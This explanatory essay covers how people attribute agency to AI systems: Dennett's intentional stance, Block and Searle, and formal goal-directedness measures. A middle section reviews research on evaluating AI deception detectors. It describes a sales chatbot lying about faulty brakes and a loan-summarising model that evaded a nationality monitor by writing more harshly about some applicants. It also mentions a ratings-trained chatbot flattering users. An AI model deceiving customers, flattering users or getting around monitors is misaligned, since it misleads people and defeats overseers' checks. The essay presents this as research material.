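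The incentive to shift blame onto an AI is plausible, and Air Canada acted on something like it, but there isn't much evidence that the public accepts the excuse. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, found that describing an AI as the one who acts changes how people assign responsibility. But people can blame the software more without blaming the company less. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, which pools psychological experiments, finds that people treat some AI systems as moral agents even when they don't think the systems are conscious or have free will, but that they also hold the users, programmers and manufacturers responsible. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite research suggesting that when a robot does harm, people tend to look for another human to hold accountable.

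The best reply to Timaite and Castelle is that a system's effects don't depend on what people call it. Chan and colleagues mention evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A tenant pays the same rent whether she thinks of the algorithm as an agent or a formula, or has never heard of it. Chan and colleagues also discuss recommendation systems trained to maximise a measure such as engagement over a long period. Such a system has an incentive to change what its users like, because users with more predictable tastes may be easier to keep watching. Chai and Railton similarly argue that agential systems create distinctive risks.

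This reply counts against the claim that agency is only a status, but it doesn't show that all four characteristics are inside the model. For example, directness of impact rises when a manager stops checking a system's payments before they go out, even if nobody has changed the code, so Timaite and Castelle are right that the surroundings matter. *A Sociological Eye on AI* (Solaroli and Garzonio, 2026) reports that social scientists increasingly study generative AI this way, asking how it redistributes power and responsibility among people and machines. That question has an answer even when the people involved are wrong about it.

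Some effects do depend on whether people attribute agency to a system. In research that Chan and colleagues cite, people in an emergency followed a robot into further danger, apparently because they credited it with the competence of its designers. A patient may take a chatbot's advice more seriously if she thinks of the chatbot as an adviser. Anicker is leading a project on such effects that runs until March 2028. According to *Large Language Models as communicative actors*, the project's page at the German research institute DIID, its experiments will test whether the agency people attribute to a language model changes its influence on their attitudes and intentions.

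### How to study attribution

In the classic 1944 experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked a first group of 34 students just to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others saw living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) connects this with the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding based on quite superficial replies.

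Free descriptions are revealing but hard to compare. In 2019, Serena Marchesi and colleagues published the *InStance* questionnaire, which has 34 short picture stories about a humanoid robot, iCub. Each story has a slider between a mental explanation and a mechanical one. If iCub leans towards an opponent's playing cards, for example, the two explanations are that it was trying to cheat and that it had lost its balance. On average, people slightly favoured the mechanical explanations, although they favoured the mental ones for some stories. A slider left in the middle is ambiguous, because the person may think that both explanations are right or may have no idea.

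In a 2024 experiment, Anicker and Flaßhoff used conversations instead of pictures. People talked to ChatGPT and then filled in a questionnaire, and some regarded the chatbot as agentic while others didn't. Timaite and Castelle take this to support the view that agency consists in observers ascribing it. The experiment does show that observers differ, but people can also disagree when there is a fact of the matter, such as whether a shape on the horizon is a ship.

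*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a larger study in which, according to the Sentience Institute, 975 participants rated 26 AI and non-AI entities. They placed the AI systems' agency, in the sense of planning and acting, between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. They thought ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, but judged a self-driving Tesla to be as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. A researcher who had asked only about planning would have missed the judgment about responsibility. The ratings also predate most of today's AI agents, so people may well rate current systems higher.

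What people say about a system can also conflict with how they treat it. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, compared AI-powered driving assistants with a tool that had no AI. According to PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* (2023), participants insisted that the AI assistants were just tools but held them partly responsible for how the human driver fared, which they didn't do for the tool without AI. The University of Münster's *Qualitative Study on Usage Practices of ChatGPT published* describes a similar conflict among students of communication and computer science in 2026. Most called ChatGPT a tool or an assistant, but the way they used it suggested they also treated it as a partner.

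A housing association that wants to know whether tenants treat its AI repairs assistant as an agent must first decide which signs would count. Timaite and Castelle suggest asking whether users would blame or praise an AI agent, consider it answerable, or give it a present and expect one back. For a repairs assistant, a good test is whether tenants ask it to justify a cancelled visit or go straight to staff.

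The association could then randomly assign 400 tenants to two versions of the assistant that make identical bookings. One introduces itself as Robin and writes "I've moved your appointment", while the other displays "Appointment moved". If 60% of tenants demand an explanation from Robin and 25% demand one from the nameless version, the wording accounts for a difference of about 35 percentage points, subject to sampling error. To judge whether 60% is high, the association would also need to compare it with the rates for a human clerk and a plain online form.

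Tenants should rate the responsibility of the assistant, the staff and the software company separately. If they have to divide 100 points among the three, every point of blame for the assistant takes one away from the humans, so the study will seem to confirm that blame shifts even if tenants don't think it does. The association should also check what tenants know about the system. *Limits of Autonomy* (Bryson 2026) describes a pilot study of humanoid robots in which making the robot's workings visible improved people's understanding of it and reduced the autonomy they saw in it. People other than tenants also decide whether to treat the assistant as an agent. If an ombudsman holds the association responsible for every cancelled visit, the assistant has no standing as an agent in matters of compensation, however many tenants argue with it.

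A study of this kind describes how people assign responsibility, and they may assign it badly. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a set of experiments on harm involving AI, states that it aims to describe and explain such judgements. It points out that legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense, so the results could help to predict what a court will decide, but they would not show whether the decision was right.

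These studies also can't show whether seeing an agent helps anyone predict what it will do, which is the test that matters for Dennett. One reason to expect false alarms is Justin Barrett's theory, described by Freire and colleagues, that humans evolved to detect agents too readily because mistaking a bush for a predator is much less dangerous than missing a real one. Heider and Simmel recorded what their students saw but didn't check whether the students who saw a bully could tell where the large triangle would go next. An experimenter could test this by stopping the film halfway, asking one group to predict the next move from what the triangle "wants" and another from its speed and direction, and counting each group's correct answers.

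## Applying Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett based his account of belief on whether seeing a system as an agent helps us predict it, a test that Heider and Simmel left out. He began with practical advice on predicting a complicated system. One can accept that advice without accepting the stronger claim he later defended, that a system we can reliably predict by treating it as an agent really does have beliefs and desires.

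### Predicting a chess program

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explains the three stances with a chess-playing computer. Suppose Ann is playing against one and leaves her knight where the computer can capture it. If it does, she can win a rook a few moves later. She wants to know whether it will take the knight.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the steps of the intentional stance. Ann first decides to treat the program as a rational agent. She then works out what it ought to believe: where every piece stands, what the rules allow and what follows from them, including that taking the knight would lose the rook. Next she works out what it ought to want, which is to checkmate her and, as a means to that, to win more material than it loses. Finally, she predicts what an agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Players usually count a knight as three points and a rook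 as five, so the capture would leave the program two points down, and she predicts that it will leave the knight alone.

A programmer who has read the code might disagree. If the program looks only four moves ahead and would lose the rook on the sixth, he will predict from the design stance that it will take the knight. A technician who notices that the computer's power supply is failing will predict from the physical stance that it won't move at all. Ann assumes that the program works as designed and that the design is good, the programmer assumes only that it works as designed, and the technician assumes neither. So when the predictions conflict, the physical one overrides the design one, which overrides the intentional one. But Dennett (1991) points out in *Real Patterns* that the safer predictions usually take far more work.

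By 1971, the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from the code. Dennett concluded that an opponent's best hope of predicting the computer's move was to work out which move was most rational. He considered the choice of stance practical. The same person can take the intentional stance while playing against the computer, the design stance while improving it and the physical stance while repairing it.

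The method rarely picks out a single move, but usually only a few of the legal moves are reasonable, so Ann can rule out the rest. Her predictions also depend on her skill at chess. Chess programs now play far better than any human, so she often can't work out the best move, though she can still be confident that she will lose. Dennett makes a similar point about people. We can often be sure which side a politician will take, even though nobody can predict the politician's exact words.

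### Choosing the beliefs and desires

Ann knows what the program is after from the rules of chess. For people and animals, Dennett's rule of thumb is to assume that they believe all the truths that bear on their interests and that their experience has made available. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his work for AI safety readers, illustrates this with people discussing AI in a pub while a football match is on television. Those who care only about football will probably know the score but not who said what about AI. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will itself consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man wrongly thinks that a shop is open because he knows that his sister said so and that she is usually reliable.

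To attribute desires, the observer starts with those nearly everyone has, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the person believes will help satisfy them. Very specific desires usually depend on language, since it is hard to see how someone could show a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette without asking for one.

Predictions from the intentional stance sometimes fail, as when a colleague walks past a sign offering free lunch. According to Dennett, people first revise their view of what he knew (perhaps he didn't see the sign) or how much he wanted the lunch, and only later question his rationality. If he remains unpredictable, they give up the intentional stance and look for patterns in how he responds, which is a kind of design stance.

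This freedom to revise is a problem because an observer can make almost any behaviour look rational by inventing suitable beliefs. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The observer correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but she already knew that it would and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The stance has to let her predict things she couldn't predict without it.

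Someone testing a system should therefore write down its supposed beliefs and desires before watching it, and choose situations where a simpler rule leads to a different prediction. In one of Dennett's examples, an experimenter trains a mouse to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food, then moves the bar an inch further away. An observer who has recorded only the mouse's movements should expect it to jab its nose into empty air, while one who attributes to the mouse a desire for food and a belief that pressing the bar will bring it should expect a fifth step.

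### Whether real belief takes anything more

Realist defenders of the standard theory would say that Ann's success leaves open whether the program really believes anything. In 1971, Dennett set this question aside. He defined an *intentional system* as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and said that calling these "belief-analogues" instead would change none of the predictions. By 1981, he held that any system whose behaviour we can predict this way, reliably and in great variety, is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, the program believes that its rook is in danger if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour.

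This seems absurd for a thermostat, which Dennett accepts as a minimal case. One might grant it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on, but it has no concept of heat. If an engineer connected the same device to a different sensor and a valve, it would control the water level in a tank, so nothing inside it makes its states about temperature in particular.

Now suppose the engineer adds a camera that can recognise shivering people, a microphone through which they can complain, and enough knowledge of geography for the device to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. The device also chooses and buys its own fuel. It would be very hard to put it in charge of a water tank instead, because it would detect the change and respond. Its states are now much more definitely about heat and about this room. According to Dennett, real belief doesn't begin at any particular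 point in this series, which has people at its far end. So although his criterion mentions only behaviour, a system needs a complex interior to meet it, because nothing simple could respond appropriately in so many ways.

Dennett uses Martians to answer the worry that people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who aren't clever enough to predict them by physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested imagining Martians who find humans as simple as engineers find thermostats. They can predict everything people do from the movements of particles, without mentioning beliefs. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone. But they wouldn't see that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would also have placed the order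 and had the same effect on the market.

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. They watch Mrs Gardner tell someone on the phone to pick up some wine on the way home with the boss. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. This success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only by tracking an enormous number of events, including a car braking at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision.

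*Grokking the Intentional Stance* presents the Martians as evidence that having intentions is partly relative to the observer. This fits Dennett's 1971 claim that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. But by 1981, Dennett wanted to discourage that reading. He argued that observers are free to take the stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

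Dennett later made the idea of an objective pattern more precise. For him, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a frame of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars, with random errors added. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, sending the rule and a list of the errors takes far fewer. Ten bits are enough to locate one dot among 900, so the list takes about 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code still needs only about 730 bits for the errors. If each dot has an even chance of being wrong, the rule no longer shortens the description, so there is no pattern left.

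A description in terms of beliefs and desires can also be short. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, roughly ten trillion of these cells could form a computer that plays chess. Someone who knew only the rule for the cells could predict it perfectly, but would have to calculate trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognised it as a chess player would sometimes be wrong, but could work out its most likely move in her head.

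Two observers may find different patterns in the same person. Dennett imagines two men, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she does, Jones can count this among the errors he allowed for, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett says that if both men do equally well over many predictions, there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

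This is hard to accept about something so serious. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, argues that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for the job Dennett gives it, and that Dennett avoids discussing exactly how the intentional level relates to the physical ones. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that question by saying that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain. If he is right, those structures could settle the disagreement about Ella. In 1981, Dennett expected some version of this idea to prove correct, but insisted that the pattern in people's behaviour is real whether or not the brain contains a matching one.

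### A machine that looks up its answers

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, defends the opposite view, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He argues that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent. His best-known example is a machine whose programmers have stored a sensible reply to everything a person could type in a conversation of limited length. The machine would seem as thoughtful as its programmers, although it only looks up the conversation so far in a table and prints the stored reply.

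A defender of Dennett can reply that nobody could build the table. If a person has 1,000 sensible things to type at each of twenty turns, the table must cover 10⁶⁰ conversations, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett calls this *combinatorial explosion*, and thinks the brain must avoid it by using compact principles that generate new behaviour. The same should hold for any real machine that converses well, in which case its behaviour is strong evidence about what is inside it.

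But Block's argument requires only that the machine be conceivable, and he seems to be right here. If we learned that a fluent talker worked from such a table, most of us would stop saying that it thinks, even though we could predict what it would type as well as before. A determined follower of Dennett could answer that our intuitions about an object larger than the Earth aren't good evidence.

The practical worry with real systems is that some of their behaviour is memorised. A chatbot that solves a famous riddle, for example, may have reasoned out the solution or recalled it. An easy way to check is to change the riddle so that the famous answer is wrong.

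### Searle on real and as-if beliefs

Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean being about something, which is broader than doing things on purpose. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, explain that a belief can be about icebergs, whereas an iceberg isn't about anything. The philosopher John Searle thinks many of the beliefs we ascribe to machines are only a manner of speaking, which he calls *as-if* intentionality. For example, people say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, or that a carburettor knows when to enrich the fuel mixture.

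Written words are about things only because people use them that way, so their intentionality is *derived*. According to *Searle*, a set of university course notes, a chess computer that "wants" to take a bishop has at most derived intentionality, which depends on its programmers. Searle holds that original intentionality depends on consciousness, and that running a program isn't enough to produce it.

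Dennett replies that nobody has the original kind. One of his examples is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. If its owner moves it to Panama, where a local coin fits the same slot, the internal state that used to register a quarter now registers the local coin. What the state is about depends on the machine's job. Dennett thinks the same is true of people, and that their job comes from evolution, since their bodies are survival machines for their genes. A supporter of Searle can object that natural selection has no purposes of its own, so human meaning has nothing to derive from.

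Behaviour can't settle this dispute, because both sides expect the same moves from the chess program. Ann can agree with Searle and still use Dennett's method. The disagreement matters when someone cites the stance's success in predicting a system as evidence that the system understands what it says or can suffer. In 1971, Dennett treated questions of consciousness and moral responsibility as separate from whether something is an intentional system, and thought them much harder to decide.

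### Unfamiliar goals and imperfect reasoning

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Dennett that treating something as an agent is a modelling choice, but thinks the stance works only if the observer already knows which goals are likely. We know this about one another and about thermostats, but we know much less about a neural network with a trillion parameters. Ngo wants to use a theory of agency to find out whether our ideas about human goals apply to such a system.

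Dennett imagined travellers who find living things on a distant planet. If natural selection has shaped these creatures, the travellers can work out what helps or threatens them, infer which goals would suit their needs, and then ascribe beliefs. An AI developer might try the same with training in place of evolution. But as Ngo points out, what a training process selects for can differ from the resulting system's goals.

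Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings. The chatbot might come to aim at helping people or at pleasing them. As long as users give high ratings to helpful answers, its behavior is consistent with both goals. But when a user is proud of a bad business plan, we would expect a chatbot that aims to help to point out the flaws, and one that aims to please to praise the plan.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, whose author Ngo mentored, suggests a partial answer, which is to require an interpretation to predict behaviour in new kinds of situation as well as familiar ones. It acknowledges that this takes extra assumptions about how the system works inside, so Ngo's point largely stands. The stance is a good way to test a guess about a system's goals, but with an unfamiliar system we need another source for the guess.

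Ngo also objects that Dennett doesn't account for *bounded rationality*, which means pursuing a goal with limited time, memory or skill, and so not always taking the best action. A beginner at chess, for example, wants to win but plays badly. Ngo believes that finding such an agent's goals requires looking at how it thinks, and he lists six traits to look for.

Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate as the evidence requires. Once Ann learns that the program looks only four moves ahead, she can ask what the best move would be for a player with that limit. This works because the limit is simple. Dennett admits that predictions become cumbersome as the number of imperfections grows, and that the observer eventually takes the design stance.

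The philosopher Stephen Stich had raised a similar objection with the example of a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass and gives 11 cents change from a quarter. Assuming that the boy is rational doesn't make it obvious which false belief to ascribe to him. He may have subtracted wrongly, miscounted the coins or misremembered the price. To test these explanations, an observer could ask him what 25 minus 12 is, or watch him serve the next customer. Dennett thinks that in some cases, such as self-deception, there is no fact about exactly what the person believes, even given complete evidence.

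### Language models and role-play

Dennett's method is difficult to apply to language models. His rule for attributing beliefs relies on what a system has learned from its surroundings, but a model's training text includes contradictory opinions on almost everything. Comfort and survival are poor guides to which desires to attribute to a model. A short instruction can also change much of a model's output.

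Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind show why this matters in practice in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A deception detector is a method for telling when an AI system is trying to deceive someone. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the field doesn't have enough such examples, because the labels depend on what the model believes and wants. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

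Suppose a company tells a chatbot to sell a car and mentions that the brakes are faulty. A customer asks about the brakes, and the chatbot says they are excellent. It may be trying to mislead the customer, or it may only have learned to praise whatever it sells.

Smith and colleagues use a classification of animal deception to separate these possibilities. A stick insect fools predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may understand what its owner will think, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. A bluffing poker player would act differently if she had different beliefs about her opponent.

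A researcher can test the chatbot in the same way by telling it that the customer has already read a report on the brakes. If it wanted to mislead him, it should stop praising the brakes, because the lie can no longer work. If it keeps praising them, habit is the better explanation.

Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model then approved or rejected the applications. The training rewarded the summarising model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It could have been planning to hide its reasons, or it could have acquired a reflex to write more harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the reflex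 is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but that only further investigation could establish which explanation is right.

Role-play is a harder case because a chatbot playing a character responds to the same cues the character would. If it is playing a cunning salesman, it will change its story when the customer knows about the brakes. The intentional stance then predicts its words very well, but the predictions rely on the character's beliefs and desires. Smith and colleagues find it unclear whether such a model intends to deceive or is just following an instruction to act a part. This problem affects much of the research. Models in their usual role of honest assistant have historically been hard to push into deception, so researchers have often put them in fictional scenarios that encourage it.

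A prompt may also change what the model believes. If a user writes that the year is 2040 and that Australia has moved its capital to Perth, the model may then name Perth as the capital. This contradicts what it says in other conversations, but it may be an honest answer based on what the user told it. Smith and colleagues found prompts that appeared to have this effect, so a contradiction between two conversations doesn't prove that the model lied in either.

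In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that we think of chatbots in general as playing roles. In one of their examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object, answers the questions and finally names the object. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. A person who did this would have been lying about having chosen an object. The chatbot may never have had one in mind, although the intentional stance would have led us to treat it as if it did throughout the game. A chatbot can avoid this by writing its choice in private notes before the first question, because the notes fix the object.

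The philosopher David Chalmers suggests the term *quasi-belief* for a state we can ascribe to a system by interpreting its behaviour, whether or not the system has real beliefs. Using this term avoids the dispute with Searle, but we still have to decide whether a quasi-belief belongs to the model or to the character it is playing.

Dennett's thermostat example can help us decide whether a belief belongs to a model or only to the role it is playing. His simple thermostat would have the same states whether it controlled a room or a water tank, so there is little reason to say it has beliefs about a room. Similarly, if a model asserts something in one role and drops it in the next, there is little reason to ascribe the belief to the model itself. Other beliefs persist when the role changes. A coding assistant still writes working programs after a user tells it to talk like a pirate, so its knowledge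 of programming belongs to the model, while its love of treasure is part of the pirate role.

Similarly, a researcher could give the car-selling chatbot a separate form for recording known faults. If it writes "brakes" there while telling the customer that the brakes are excellent, the prompt probably hasn't changed its belief about them. But the form is also a new context, which might have changed the answer. Smith and colleagues think the beliefs and goals of current language models may, in the worst case, be underdetermined. Dennett could accept that in that case there is no fact about what the model believes, whereas a realist like Fodor would keep looking for the answer inside the network.

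## Calculating how well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett left it to the observer to judge how well the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour. Some AI researchers have tried to turn this judgement into a calculation, so that people who disagree about a system can check each other's calculations. Their methods all require the observer to make some choices first, such as which goals to consider and where the system ends and its surroundings begin.

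### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* reacts to its inputs according to a rule, whereas an *agent* does whatever best serves a goal. They think an observer can describe any physical system either way, so they calculate which description predicts its behaviour better.

In the paper's example, a simulated triangle moves up, down, left or right around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the square ahead. That square can hold a wall, one of the balloons or nothing, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 possible situations. A rule assigns one of four moves to each situation, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. If the triangle is an agent, it is trying to reach one of the four balloons, and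 it usually takes one of the best steps towards that balloon but sometimes takes a different step.

An observer who doesn't know which rule or goal is the right one can average over all of them. Suppose there were only two possible devices, equally likely beforehand, and one would produce the observed path with probability 0.2 while the other never would. The average, called a *mixture*, gives the path a probability of 0.1. Orseau and colleagues calculate one mixture for devices and another for agents. They treat devices and agents as equally likely at the start, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the triangle is an agent is

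P(agent) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the path under the agent mixture and D is its probability under the device mixture.

Any particular long path is very improbable, so Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of each probability, in units called *nats*. Lower scores mean better predictions. Giving each of the four moves an equal chance scores ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, per step. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the difference between two scores gives the odds in favour of the lower-scoring prediction.

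| Behaviour | Device mixture | Agent mixture | Difference | Odds | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 19.47 | 290 million to 1 for a device | Almost 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 6.85 | 940 to 1 for an agent | 99.9% |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | 2.47 | 12 to 1 for a device | 8% |

The triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, over which random guessing would have given a total log loss of 34.66 nats. The device mixture's loss was far lower than that, and the agent mixture's was slightly higher. A device could also have gone straight to the balloon, but the observer would have had to learn its reaction to each situation separately, whereas an agent had only four possible goals.

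In the random case, both descriptions predict the triangle badly. Random guessing over its 100 steps would have given a loss of only 138.63 nats, less than either mixture's. The calculation still makes the triangle 92% likely to be a device, because the device description is less bad and the method allows no third possibility, so Bayes' rule divides all the probability between the two. Anyone using the method should compare both mixtures' losses with that of random guessing before trusting the percentage.

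The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards the green one. The device mixture scored 64.49 nats and agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, so the odds favoured a device by about a trillion to one. But when Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agents' score fell to 30.30, and the same path became overwhelming evidence for an agent.

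The starting odds usually matter less. An observer who initially thought an agent was a thousand times less likely than a device would consider the two almost equally likely after seeing the triangle go straight to the balloon. A second, equally clear path would convince her that it was an agent.

The method also tolerates some incompetence. One triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the method still classified it as an agent by a margin of 11.49 nats. This partly answers Ngo's objection about bounded rationality. However, the calculation treats mistakes as random slips, while a chess program that looks only four moves ahead makes the same kind of mistake every time.

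### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. Entropy here means the randomness of a policy.

In their simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell where it is, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The calculation goes as follows:

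1. Choose a goal and score the outcomes. Getting the cheese scores 1 and missing it scores −1.
2. Work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at each level of success. For every average score a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. Here, that policy moves towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The number β is zero for a mouse that moves at random, large for one that nearly always goes to the cheese, and negative for one that tends to avoid it.
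3. Find the β that best predicts the actual mouse. The formula gives 0.8 when β = ln 2, because 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.
4. Calculate the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to what the mouse does. This is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
5. Subtract the same figure for random guessing, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats.

If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best policy predicts it perfectly. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the score is 0.69 nats. A mouse that moves at random scores zero.

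We can also read the score as the strength of the evidence that the mouse isn't moving at random. Ten decisions by the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time would typically provide 1.9 nats of evidence, or odds of about 7 to 1. Ten by the mouse that always goes there would provide 6.9 nats, or about 1,000 to 1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes a related comparison between an AI agent's moves and the best policy.

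MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is never negative and that its maximum depends on the number of options. The maximum is ln 2 (about 0.69) for one choice between two options and ln 4 (about 1.39) for one choice among four, and the maximums for separate decisions add up. A robot may therefore score higher than a mouse only because it faced more choices, without being more goal-directed.

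They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, and that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score. Rescaling shouldn't matter, because utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for the commuter's journeys express the same preferences as 100, 60 and 0.

But the proof also allows multiplication by a negative number, which turns a liking for cheese into an aversion. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore scores 0.69, the same as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they measure how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely as always getting it. That is reasonable for someone looking for any sign of purpose, but someone who wants to know whether a system is pursuing its users' safety must also check that it isn't working against that safety. MacDermott and colleagues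 suggest giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance.

Another of their theorems concerns means and ends. Suppose a robot fetches a key to open a door, and its actions affect the door only through whether it has the key. The robot will then score at least as high for goal-directedness towards the key as towards the door. Observers can therefore find evidence of a goal before the final outcome, but they can't tell from the score whether the robot wants the key for its own sake.

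If nobody knows what the goal might be, a computer can search a set of utility functions for the one that predicts best. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, where an agent had to reach a target region. They varied the target's length from one to four squares and scored the best policy for each length. The score for the actual goal was 37.8 nats with a one-square target and 18.9 with a four-square target, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. The score for the best-fitting goal that the search found stayed between 32 and 36. The agent was heading for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal predicted its route very well. An observer who saw only the route could easily have concluded that the agent didn't care about the other squares.

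### What would happen if actions had different effects

A system can also get a high score by luck. If the cheese is always on the right, a clockwork mouse that can only turn right scores 0.69. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) excludes this mouse by defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

They illustrate this with a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If the ice gets worse and the mouse ends up on the side it chooses only a quarter of the time, choosing left gives it the 0.7 chance. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had time to learn about the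 new ice will switch to the left, while the clockwork mouse will keep turning right.

Kenton and colleagues object that the method of Orseau and colleagues looks only at what a system actually does, so it may mistake a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe for an agent. This seems a little unfair, because the rock can also be described very simply as a device that stays where it is. But they are right that watching a system in one unchanging setting can't show whether it has a goal or just happens to behave as if it did.

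Their test needs experiments, which are easy to run in a simulation but may be impossible with a government or a wild animal. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the analyst must label some variables in a causal model as *mechanisms*, meaning the rules by which other variables work, such as how slippery the ice is. They show that the test can find an agent when the model includes these labels and no agent when it doesn't, even for the same mouse.

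The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold, so on this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its designers is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for most programs that learn by trial and error. The training process would adapt to a changed world, but the finished program generally wouldn't, because its policy no longer changes.

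### Dependence on a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement of agency depends on choices like these. Their definition, based largely on a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on the *reference frame*, the set of choices the observer has already made.

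They illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person uses a stick to feel their way around, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. We can also reverse the point of view completely, at least in mathematics. In a standard formal model, an agent turns observations into actions and an environment turns actions into observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that swapping observations and actions therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

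Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes, as with the thermostat and its designers. Whether it adapts likewise depends on what the observer counts as adaptation. A working thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes but always follows the same rule, so it adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself must change.

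The condition about goals causes the most trouble, because every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A utility function that scores every outcome zero even fits all behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

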